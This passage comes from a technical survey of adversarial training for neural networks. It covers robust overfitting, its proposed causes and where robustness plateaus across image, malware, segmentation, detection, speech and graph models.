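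Random rounding gave the best protection, probably because it trained the detector on a wider range of altered programs. Over training, it generated about four times as many distinct malware vectors as there were original files, while adding one feature per step produced hardly any new ones. Variety in the training attack therefore seems to matter for binary features, as random noise does for images.

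### Local linearity when inputs are 0 or 1

No program has a feature value of 0.3, but the neural network that reads the features can still compute an output for 0.3, and so it has a gradient. An attacker uses that gradient to predict what will happen when features switch from 0 to 1. For a set J of added features, the linear approximation is

$$L\Big(x+\sum_{j\in J} e_j\Big) \approx L(x)+\sum_{j\in J}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

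where e_j stands for switching on feature j. Local linearity then means that the gradient predicts the effect of each switch correctly, and that the effects of several switches add up. The step is as large as the whole range of the feature, so there is less reason to expect this than for a small change in a pixel.

The approximation can fail in the same way it does for FGSM. Suppose that adding either of two function calls makes a malicious program look harmless, but the detector has learned to treat the pair as suspicious. The gradient points toward adding both, so a one-step attack adds them together and fails, while an attack that adds one and checks the result succeeds. If training used only the one-step attack, the detector could learn many such combinations and reach a low training loss while remaining easy to evade.

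Binary inputs therefore do not rule out a collapse, and the small-norm prediction is too strong for detectors that take feature vectors as input. A direct test would train a detector with one-step additions and, after every epoch, measure evasion with a multi-step attack limited to the same number of added features. DeepTrust's version of free training is fairly close to the training in this test, but it keeps the alteration between updates, so it searches further than a true single-step method.

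The same reasoning applies to text. A language model converts each word into a list of learned numbers, and an attack can shift those numbers slightly or replace whole words. Single-step training on small shifts has the same weakness as FGSM training on images. When an attack replaces several words at once, whether to fool a classifier or to raise a document's rank in a search engine, its success depends on whether the effects of the replacements add up. A model trained on small shifts may also fail against word replacement, but that failure alone would not be catastrophic overfitting, because the two attacks have different perturbation sets.

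## Whether robust performance falls with longer training

Training against a multi-step attack usually avoids a sudden collapse in robust performance, but a slower decline can still occur. Rice and colleagues found this decline by training classifiers to the end of their schedules and tracking robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust error on test images reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling, so practitioners tend to train for as long as they can.

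The same thing happened on four datasets and with two kinds of limit on the attacker. In the table, the lowest error comes from the best single epoch, and the final error is the average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Limit on changes | Lowest robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per value | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | Euclidean length 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
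| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The smallest rises may partly reflect chance, because the lowest point of a noisy curve always looks better than its average. The ImageNet figures are also rough. Rice and colleagues obtained them by continuing to train models that another group had released, and the final error at 4/255 varied a lot between epochs. (Their text gives the Euclidean limit for ImageNet as 128/255 instead of 76/255.)

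Because the decline followed a cut in the learning rate, the researchers also tried smoother schedules. Error still rose late in training, and its lowest point was higher than with a sudden cut.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a smaller CIFAR-10 network had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at its best epoch. Two standard penalties on large weights and two kinds of data augmentation all did worse when training ran to the end, with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Wider networks reached lower errors, but the gap between the best and final epochs remained.

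Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, which penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and altered images, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training early and reached 42.3% with the same architecture and test attack. When they trained with TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They concluded that stopping PGD training early could match virtually all the gains that recent methods had made over it.

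### Too little data

Rice and colleagues regarded robust overfitting as a general property of adversarial training, a position close to the min-max view. One possible reason for the overfitting is the need for more data that Schmidt and colleagues described. *Does Order Matter* (2026), a theoretical study, still treats that need as established.

When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the steady decline in robust performance largely disappeared. Robust error still varied so much between epochs that its final average, 47.1%, was no better than with early stopping alone. Choosing a good epoch lowered the error to 40.2%.

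However, a shortage of images cannot be the whole explanation, because leaving out difficult images helps. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how confidently a group of models gave them the correct label, then trained only on the top-ranked images. Robust overfitting decreased as the quality of the selected images rose.

### Hard and mislabelled examples

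Dong, Liu and Shang propose that adversarial training creates wrong labels, because an altered image keeps the original's label even though the alteration may have made its content more ambiguous. Suppose an attack changes 1,000 similar cat pictures so that each has a 90% chance of showing a cat. Training still labels all 1,000 as cats, so about 100 labels are effectively wrong. This can happen even if "cat" remains the most likely class for every picture, so the proposal is consistent with the wide separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured.

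For attacks that follow the true class probabilities, the share of wrong labels p_e satisfies, apart from a sampling term,

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

where q is the average probability of the correct label on clean images, and L, σ_m and σ_M describe how the class probabilities change and curve around an image. When ε is small, the first term dominates, so label noise grows with ε and shrinks as the images become clearer. Robust overfitting depends on ε and on image quality in the same way.

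Dong, Liu and Shang also made a fixed set of altered images and trained on it without any further attacks. The model still overfitted at ε = 16/255, but random noise as large as 80/255 caused no overfitting. This suggests that the harm comes from changes to an image's meaning rather than from noise itself.

Their account predicts that robust test error can fall, rise and then fall again, as test error can in ordinary training when many labels are wrong. Rice and colleagues did not see this second fall, but in a fairly large network on CIFAR-10, robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it never rose. The late decline in robustness may therefore be temporary for some models, though few projects could train for that long.

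Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, tested whether networks can memorize altered images. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so that a network could fit the data only by memorizing it. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the network has enough capacity to memorize them. They attribute robust overfitting to labels that train the network to be completely confident, even on images close to the boundary between classes, and they largely removed the overfitting by penalizing overconfident predictions.

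Adversarially trained networks do not memorize all of their training data, however. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that a stronger training attack lowered accuracy on clean training images from 99.98% to 86.03%, and presents evidence that the network does not learn some mislabelled images. Memorization can explain robust overfitting only if the network fits some of the difficult images late in training.

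Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified which images these might be. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each model at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and only 1,559 for WRN-34-10, a much larger one. Most of these images are not mislabelled, because a larger network can learn them.

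Lee and Chung then replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with images ResNet-18 could not learn. Robust overfitting worsened as they replaced more images. They also proved that this can happen in a two-layer network. The network first learns the robust feature it can represent. The remaining images contain a different feature that it cannot represent, so their loss stays high and keeps changing the weights until the network fits at least one of these images by memorizing its random noise. An attacker can then add the memorized noise to new images. In the proof, robust test error approaches zero when the training set has no unlearnable images, but stays at about 50% or more when it has even a few.

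The proof assumes a network that cannot detect one feature, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible. Lee and Chung support the mechanism with distillation experiments, in which a student network learns from the class probabilities of a robust teacher. The student's robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 points between its peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain about them. The two teachers differed in other ways, but the result held for five distillation methods, and a teacher's uncertainty on these images also predicted the student's robustness across a larger set of teachers.

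*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* offers a related explanation. In its main experiment, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200. Until then, the network relied increasingly on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Afterwards it relied on them less, because wheels also raise the score for "truck", which the training loss penalizes when the label assigns all probability to "car". But wheels still help to distinguish a car from a frog. Training on a teacher model's probabilities preserved the shared features and reduced overfitting.

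### Sharp minima

Other researchers studied the sharpness of minima, meaning how much a small change in the weights raises the loss. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that the robust loss became much sharper during overfitting, and that early stopping gave flatter minima. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) proves that adversarial training increases sharpness in a simple linear classifier. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), a theoretical study, argues that memorization makes the loss flat locally, on the training data, but not globally.

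Sharpness may result from overfitting rather than cause it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that common ways of reducing overfitting often lead to sharper minima, yet the resulting models generalize better and are more robust to average-case perturbations. These models were not adversarially trained, so the result does not directly contradict Stutz and colleagues, but it does make it risky to infer overfitting from sharpness alone.

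Memorization of hard examples has the strongest recent support of the three explanations, because Lee and Chung changed the number of such examples and overfitting changed with it. Their work also favours the combination view, since whether an image is hard depends on the network. The conditional result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* also favours this view.

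### What the other tasks show

Detecting robust overfitting requires measuring robust performance on both training and test data at several points in the same run. The evidence from the other tasks is much more limited.

| Task | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Full training curves on four datasets | Observed |
| Malware detection | Three checkpoints within one epoch | Looked for a change over time, no decline found |
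| Semantic segmentation | Final scores from shorter and longer runs | Not measured within a run, no clear decline between runs |
| Object detection | Mostly final scores | Not established |
| Speech recognition | Final scores | Not established |

### Semantic segmentation

Croce and colleagues trained each of two segmentation networks on ADE20K twice, once for 32 epochs and once for 128. All four runs began from a robust backbone and used five attack steps with a perturbation limit of 4/255. They used SEA to measure the scores under attack.

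| Network | Epochs | Clean mIoU (%) | mIoU at 4/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | 32 | 25.2 | 13.7 | 56.2 | 30.6 |
| UPerNet | 128 | 31.7 | 17.2 | 55.5 | 26.4 |
| Segmenter | 32 | 26.0 | 14.2 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| Segmenter | 128 | 28.7 | 14.9 | 55.3 | 33.3 |

At the perturbation limit used in training, longer runs barely changed pixel accuracy and raised mIoU. The only sizeable fall was 4.2 points for UPerNet at twice that limit, which is weak evidence of robust overfitting because the network had not been trained against perturbations that large. On Pascal VOC, training with an ordinary backbone and five attack steps for 300 epochs instead of 50 improved pixel accuracy at every limit, for example from 22.0% to 23.7% at 12/255.

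These runs cannot rule out a decline either. Each one lowers its learning rate gradually until training ends, so a 32-epoch run may already have passed its peak robust performance. Comparing its final score with that of a longer run would then compare two overfitted models.

Training curves may be scarce partly because strong attacks take so much computation. SEA takes 900 steps per image, or about 1.3 million forward and backward passes for the 1,449 validation images of Pascal VOC. Training for 50 epochs with five attack steps takes about 2.5 million passes. Testing ten checkpoints on the full validation set would therefore take about five times as much computation as training, but testing them on a sample of 100 images would take less than half as much as training.

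A check for robust overfitting in image classifiers can mislead if the training run is short. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the last checkpoint was always the best and concluded that its method avoids robust overfitting. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, robust accuracy was 27%, 31% and 33% at the last three checkpoints, so it was still rising when training stopped. The same study trained segmentation models for only 2,500 updates.

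### Malware detection

Lucas and colleagues measured robustness after 10,000, 25,000 and 55,000 batches (one epoch). They averaged the results over models trained with different numbers of attack iterations. For models trained on Disp, which moves blocks of instructions, the attack's success rate fell from 90% before adversarial training to 21% after 10,000 batches and 14% after 55,000. For models trained on IPR, which replaces instructions, it fell from 26% to 15% and then 10%.

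Longer training also restored much of the clean performance lost early on. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the ordinary detector caught 96.1% of malicious files. Disp training lowered this to 89.8% after 10,000 batches, but it rose to 93.7% and then 94.8% with further training. The detection rate also rose between the first and last checkpoints with training on IPR and Kreuk examples. A second detector design showed the same general trends.

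These results are evidence against an early decline, but they cover very little training. Lucas and colleagues stopped after one epoch because of the computing time and the shrinking gains. That epoch used 220,000 altered files, and about 101,000 training files were suitable for alteration, so the detector trained on an altered version of each suitable file about twice on average. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the decline began after the network had trained on altered versions of each image about 100 times.

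Lucas and colleagues also describe how a malware detector could overfit. The attacks leave some bytes unchanged, such as those in a function they cannot rewrite. If training used many altered versions of only a few programs, the detector could memorize those bytes and recognize every version without learning to resist the attack. They used a large set of programs partly to avoid this. The mechanism does not depend on small continuous changes, so robust overfitting is plausible for program files, contrary to the small-norm view.

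### Object detection and speech recognition

Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained their 50-epoch and 100-epoch detectors on different datasets, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training time. The robustness of detectors trained ten times longer than usual levels off, with no sign of a decline. For speech, Sun and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues report error rates only for finished recognizers, so their results cannot show whether an earlier checkpoint was more robust. To find out, researchers could track untargeted error against the correct transcript throughout training, on both training and test recordings.

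### Short schedules and pre-trained models

Most adversarially trained detectors and segmentation networks begin from a pre-trained backbone, and Joshi and colleagues began from a finished speech recognizer. Such models need less further training, often with small updates, so training may end before memorization begins. In Lee and Chung's two-layer network, the number of training steps before it memorizes noise is roughly

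$$T \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3\,d^{3/2}}$$

where N is the number of training examples, η the learning rate, σ₀ the size of the initial weights, σ_n the size of the noise and d the number of input values. Each step uses the whole training set, so T counts epochs. A tenth of the learning rate delays memorization by a factor of ten, and so do ten times as many examples if the other quantities stay the same. The formula assumes random initial weights, so it does not apply directly to pre-trained models, but the effect of the learning rate is relevant to Li and colleagues' best detector, whose backbone learned at a tenth of the normal rate.

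Pre-training does not prevent the decline. Rice and colleagues continued training ImageNet models that were already robust, and the models' robust error still rose by more than 20 points. Starting from a robust model may only make robust performance peak earlier in the new training run.

Selecting the best checkpoint hides any later drop in robustness. The researchers who adversarially trained Magika, the file-type detector, selected their model this way. This is sensible for a product, but the published score would be the same whether robustness then levelled off or fell sharply. Publishing the score from the end of training as well would show which happened.

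### Graph networks that have already seen the test data

Memorization can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker adds or removes links. The usual test is transductive, meaning that the network trains on the whole graph, including the test nodes and their links but not their labels. In an inductive test, the network doesn't see the test nodes during training.

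Gosch and colleagues proved that a transductive test has a trivial solution. Let G be the clean graph, G̃ the attacked one and f any trained network. A modified network can store G during training and use it in place of whatever graph it receives later:

$$\tilde f(\tilde G) = f(G)$$

The model's predictions never change under attack, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy. But it has not learned to resist attacks on new nodes.

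Real networks can come close to this solution. Earlier studies had often used self-training, in which an ordinary network predicts the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a new network trains on those predictions. Since the predictions come from the clean graph, they give the new network information about the clean test nodes. Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the robustness that had been credited to adversarial training in an earlier study. A more flexible network, trained with both methods, kept almost constant accuracy under severe attacks because it did not use the links and had memorized the predicted label for each node's features.

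Memorizing training examples lowers robust accuracy in image classification, where the test images are new, but raises it in the transductive graph test, because the test nodes were part of the training data. Robust accuracy on this test could therefore stay high throughout training even if the network would not be robust on new data.

When Gosch and colleagues kept the test nodes out of training, this shortcut no longer worked. Adversarial training still helped if the network could learn how much weight to give near and distant neighbours. On Cora-ML, a citation graph, an attack then reduced accuracy about a quarter as much as it did after ordinary training.

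## Where robust performance levels off

In many training runs, robust performance stops improving but does not decline. It can plateau over training time, as when a detector gains nothing from more epochs on the same images. It can plateau over data and model size, as when a classifier gains very little from ten times as many images and a larger network. It can also plateau across attacks, as when a malware detector resists its training attack almost perfectly but still misses most files altered by another attack, however long training continues.

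The remedy depends on the type of plateau. For example, better starting weights may raise the level at which robust performance stops improving with more training, while the remedy for a plateau across attacks is to change the attacks used in training.

### The best image classifiers

The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues tested in 2018 classified 47% of test images correctly under attack. Bunzel reports that by July 2026 the highest CIFAR-10 score on the RobustBench leaderboard was 75.28%, against a stronger set of attacks. The best scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 44.78% and 62.12%. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. All three records date from 2024, as does the newest model on the leaderboard.

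Much of the improvement came from generated images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures, can supply millions more. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model that makes more realistic images. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, which was 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many real images per class, as one would expect if a shortage of data had been limiting robustness.

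Some newer uses of diffusion models raise robust accuracy much less. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier on the diffusion model's internal features. On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far more data and larger networks could raise robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the test loss, which combines performance on clean and altered images. For generated images as good as real ones, the main formula is

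$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the loss caused by too small a network, and the second is the loss caused by too little data. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, but E remains. With lower-quality images, E is higher.

The record network in the study took somewhat more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. With one of the better image generators, the fitted formula predicts a loss of 0.61 after 10²⁵ operations, almost ten thousand times as many. Unlimited model size and data would lower the loss only to 0.56. Perfect generated images would lower that limit to 0.48, so improving the images can still reduce the loss when adding more of them no longer does.

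The formula also implies that network size and data should grow at about the same rate as compute increases, so a hundred times more compute calls for a network about 9 times larger, trained on 11 times as many images. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with the same training compute and a network less than a third as large. With more compute, they reached 73.71%.

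They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also roughly their estimate of human performance. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available at the time. The exact ceiling is uncertain because the forecast extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained. Their prediction of slow progress toward it is better supported, because the formula also predicted the loss for image generators left out of the fit.

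The record has since risen by only 1.57 points, and not through more training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, took networks that were already adversarially trained and added a simple rule to them without changing their weights. For each channel of internal features, the rule uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training images:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}} - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

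Suppose the mean μ is 2, the standard deviation σ is 0.5 and α is 0.2. The rule replaces a value of 2.06 with 2, because it is within ασ = 0.1 of the mean, and leaves 2.3 alone. Values near the mean are common and carry little information about the class, but an attacker can combine many small changes to them. The rule raised the record for robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

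Some of that gain could come from weaker attacks. The rule makes the network's response flat near the mean, which removes part of the gradient an attacker would follow. AutoAttack includes one attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this concern but may not eliminate it.

The lack of newer records is consistent with the forecast that scaling now does little to improve robustness. Another possible explanation is that groups have trained more robust networks but lost interest in submitting them to the leaderboard.

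### Why the ceiling lies below 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the test images themselves cause robust performance to level off. Three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the network with 73.71% robust accuracy. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. Some no longer showed a clear object. In others, the attack had made an object of one class look convincingly like one of another class, so the network and most of the people made the same mistake.

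If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, they would average 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. However, this estimate comes from only three raters, all from the research team. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and images designed to fool people might lower the human score further.

These invalid images weaken the small-norm view's assumption that the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Yang and colleagues had found that the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes is about seven times the usual perturbation limit. But that distance does not rule out ambiguous pictures close to one of the images. A preliminary test by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that training attacks create such pictures too, in which case the model also learns from wrong labels.

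But invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures. Removing them raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Most of the network's failures are therefore on images that people can still recognize.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for that gap. They consider all the images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions this set extends in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 values, the set for one class extends in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of the class vary in only about 20.

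If the set of images for "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it comes close to almost any image, so an attacker needs only a small change to move a picture of a dog into it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the number of directions it extends in rises from a few to all 3,072.

Salvatore and colleagues found that, across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the sets had fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than real photographs do. The correlation does not show that reducing the dimensions would make a network robust. Robust networks also tend to be less confident, typically 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold alone may shrink their sets.

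Scale appears more useful on easier tests. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the average success rate of random changes, masks, natural corruptions and similar tests fell by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. At that pace the average would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, so the trend cannot continue indefinitely. These tests do not search for the worst small change to each pixel, so the results do not contradict the much slower gains on CIFAR-10.

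### Object detection and the starting point

For object detectors, the clearest plateau appears as training gets longer. Li and colleagues adversarially trained Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, starting from a standard detector and continuing well beyond the usual schedule. Robustness rose slightly and then levelled off, far below the 32.2% mAP under attack that a much shorter run reached when it started from a robust backbone. The shorter run, labelled 2×, lasted 24 epochs, so the long one, labelled 10×, should have lasted about 120.

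The same detector, trained on the same images, levelled off at a higher mAP under attack when its backbone had already learned robust features, so the early plateau came from the starting point rather than the task. Longer training did not help from either starting point. With the robust backbone, doubling the training length changed mAP under attack from 32.2% to 31.2%.

A weak training attack does not explain the higher plateau. Li and colleagues used free training, and when they replaced it with ten-step PGD, training took ten times as long but mAP under attack was almost the same, at 32.4%.

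A better backbone did help. The table shows mAP on COCO at 4/255, under an attack on the class loss. As ImageNet classifiers, the ResNet-50 backbone had 36.4% robust accuracy and the newer ConvNeXt-T, which has a similar number of weights, had 48.8%.

| Detector | mAP under attack with ResNet-50 (%) | mAP under attack with ConvNeXt-T (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 25.2 | 31.7 |
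| DN-DETR | 27.7 | 32.0 |

The three detectors work in very different ways, but with the same backbone they score within about 2.5 points of each other. Changing the backbone changes the score by 4 to 7 points. Adversarial images also transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone, which suggests that much of the remaining weakness is in the backbone.

This result supports the combination view, since changing one part of the setup moves the plateau. It also fits the argument about data that the min-max view relies on, because a robust backbone has already been trained on far more images than the detection dataset contains. The benefit of starting from a robust backbone may therefore come largely from that extra data.

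It is unknown whether detection has its own ceiling, because nobody has fitted a scaling law for robust detectors and the test of longer training used only one detector design. Scores under attack are lowest on small objects. With ResNet-50, average precision over a range of IoU thresholds was 5–7% for small objects and 22–27% for large ones. A detector that rarely finds small objects in clean images has little performance to preserve under attack, so higher robust scores may require better detection of small objects in general.

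### Semantic segmentation

The best-known robust scores for segmentation are 71.7% pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC and 55.5% on ADE20K, both from Croce and colleagues. They are not directly comparable because the first is for changes of up to 8/255 and the second for up to 4/255. The next table shows both datasets under the same limits. All five networks started from robust backbones and were trained with five attack steps at 4/255, and the scores under attack were measured with SEA.

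| Dataset | Network | Clean pixel accuracy (%) | Pixel accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Pixel accuracy at 8/255 (%) | mIoU at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | UPerNet, smaller backbone | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 34.6 |
| Pascal VOC | UPerNet, larger backbone | 93.1 | 89.1 | 71.0 | 36.4 |
| Pascal VOC | PSPNet | 90.6 | 81.5 | 50.6 | 11.2 |
| ADE20K | UPerNet, smaller backbone | 70.5 | 55.5 | 26.4 | 4.9 |
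| ADE20K | Segmenter | 69.1 | 55.3 | 33.3 | 5.3 |

At 8/255, UPerNet keeps 77% of its clean pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC but only 37% on ADE20K. In mIoU, even the Pascal VOC network loses more than half of its clean score, and the ADE20K network loses almost all of it. On Pascal VOC, UPerNet scores 21 points higher than PSPNet, which has an older backbone. Using the larger of two backbones in UPerNet makes almost no difference. Two sizes are too few to establish a plateau, but they show no sign of an easy gain from a larger model.

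The initial backbone affects segmentation differently than detection. On Pascal VOC, a long training run from an ordinary backbone reached practically the same robust performance as a short run from a robust one, so the robust backbone only saved training time. On ADE20K, the ordinary backbone stayed behind even with four times as many epochs, though a still longer run might have closed that gap too.

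The difference between detection and segmentation on Pascal VOC may come from the size of the training attack. Li and colleagues trained with changes of up to 8/255, twice the limit that Croce and colleagues used. In the artificial task of Schmidt and colleagues, the number of examples needed for robustness grows with the square of the limit, ε, so doubling it would quadruple that number. A detector could then have too little data at a point where a segmentation model still had enough. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different backbones and attacks.

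A newer method gives modest gains over its rivals. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, propose EroSeg-AT, whose training attack begins with the pixels that the model classifies correctly but with little confidence. At step t, it attacks correct pixels whose confidence is below

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

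With their settings (τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8), the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.91 after one step and 0.98 after three, so the attack spreads quickly from uncertain pixels, often at the edges of objects, to more stable ones. The idea is that a model uses neighbouring pixels to correct isolated errors, and flipping the weakest pixels first removes that support.

Song and colleagues trained two networks on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes with seven attack steps. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, mIoU was between 21.4% and 26.6%, in each case 0.5 to 1.8 points above the best rival method. Five different training attacks gave similar scores, but the test was probably too weak to show where robust performance levels off. mIoU fell by another 8 to 13 points when the test attack went from 10 steps to 20, and more steps would probably have lowered it further. The training loss also combines clean and altered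 images, and earlier segmentation models trained on such mixtures lost nearly all their robustness under stronger attacks.

### Speech recognition

Speech studies don't yet provide enough comparable results to locate a plateau. Joshi and colleagues' adversarially trained recognizer has a word error rate of 68.84% measured against the correct transcript, while the 49.79% for Das and Chau's baseline is measured against the attacker's sentence. Sun and colleagues' 9.49% was measured without an attack.

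The limits on the attacker differ too. Joshi and colleagues let each sample change by up to 0.01, while Das and Chau limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, so changing each by 0.01 gives a length of 0.01 × √80,000, or about 2.8. For a 20-second recording, the length is about 5.7. The conversion between the two limits therefore depends on the recording's duration, and a fixed Euclidean limit allows less change per sample in a longer recording.

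Whisper's weakness to untargeted attacks suggests that ordinary training data, even in large amounts, is not enough to make a speech recognizer robust. Researchers could test separately whether adversarial training on more speech would help, by adversarially training the same recognizer on different amounts of data and attacking each version in the same way.

### Malware detectors and unfamiliar attacks

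Malware detectors can become very robust to a known attack. In a study of raw-byte detectors by Lucas and colleagues, adversarial training lowered the success rate of the block-moving Disp attack from 90% to 5%, of the instruction-replacing IPR attack from 26% to 6%, and of the byte-appending Kreuk attack from 84% to 30%. The detector thus still catches 95% of the files altered by Disp, a higher share than any CIFAR-10 classifier gets right under attack.

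Robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the test attack resembles the training attack. The network that Bostani and colleagues trained against PK-Greedy had 63.6% robust accuracy against that attack and 0.3% against EvadeDroid, although both attacks produce working Android apps. More training against PK-Greedy might have raised robust accuracy against PK-Greedy, but there is no reason to expect that it would have changed the EvadeDroid result much.

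Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues found a similar gap between altered feature values and feasible changes to programs. Their 2024 method, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to find changes that an attacker could make. Against this attack, a detector trained on gradient-based changes to its features still failed 72% of the time. Training on the feasible changes reduced the attack's success rate to zero after a few rounds, but only for changes that the method allows.

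Robustness does sometimes transfer. Lucas and colleagues found that training on some attacks also protected against others. Their later GreedyBlock detector resisted Disp, IPR and Kreuk even better, without training on any of them. In Bostani and colleagues' experiments, robustness also carried over from EvadeDroid to PK-Greedy in a network that used RAMDA's small feature set.

The successful cases suggest that training on a broad range of changes matters more than whether each altered file is realistic, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues' results with random rounding also suggest this. The choice of features also matters. When a detector uses few features, two attacks that edit an app differently may still change the same numbers, in which case a detector that resists one will resist the other.

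### The same problem in images and text

Image classifiers also fail against changes outside the perturbation set they were trained on. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may change only a few pixels but may give them any colour. When attacks could change 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, robust models trained under the usual norm limits kept only about 5% to 9% accuracy, while a model trained on few-pixel changes kept about 35%. The norm-limited models had learned to resist small changes across the whole image, which gave them little protection when a few pixels changed a lot.

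Measured robustness can also depend on the norm used to limit the attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten robust CIFAR-10 models under several norms and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points. A leaderboard score for one norm therefore overstates robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm.

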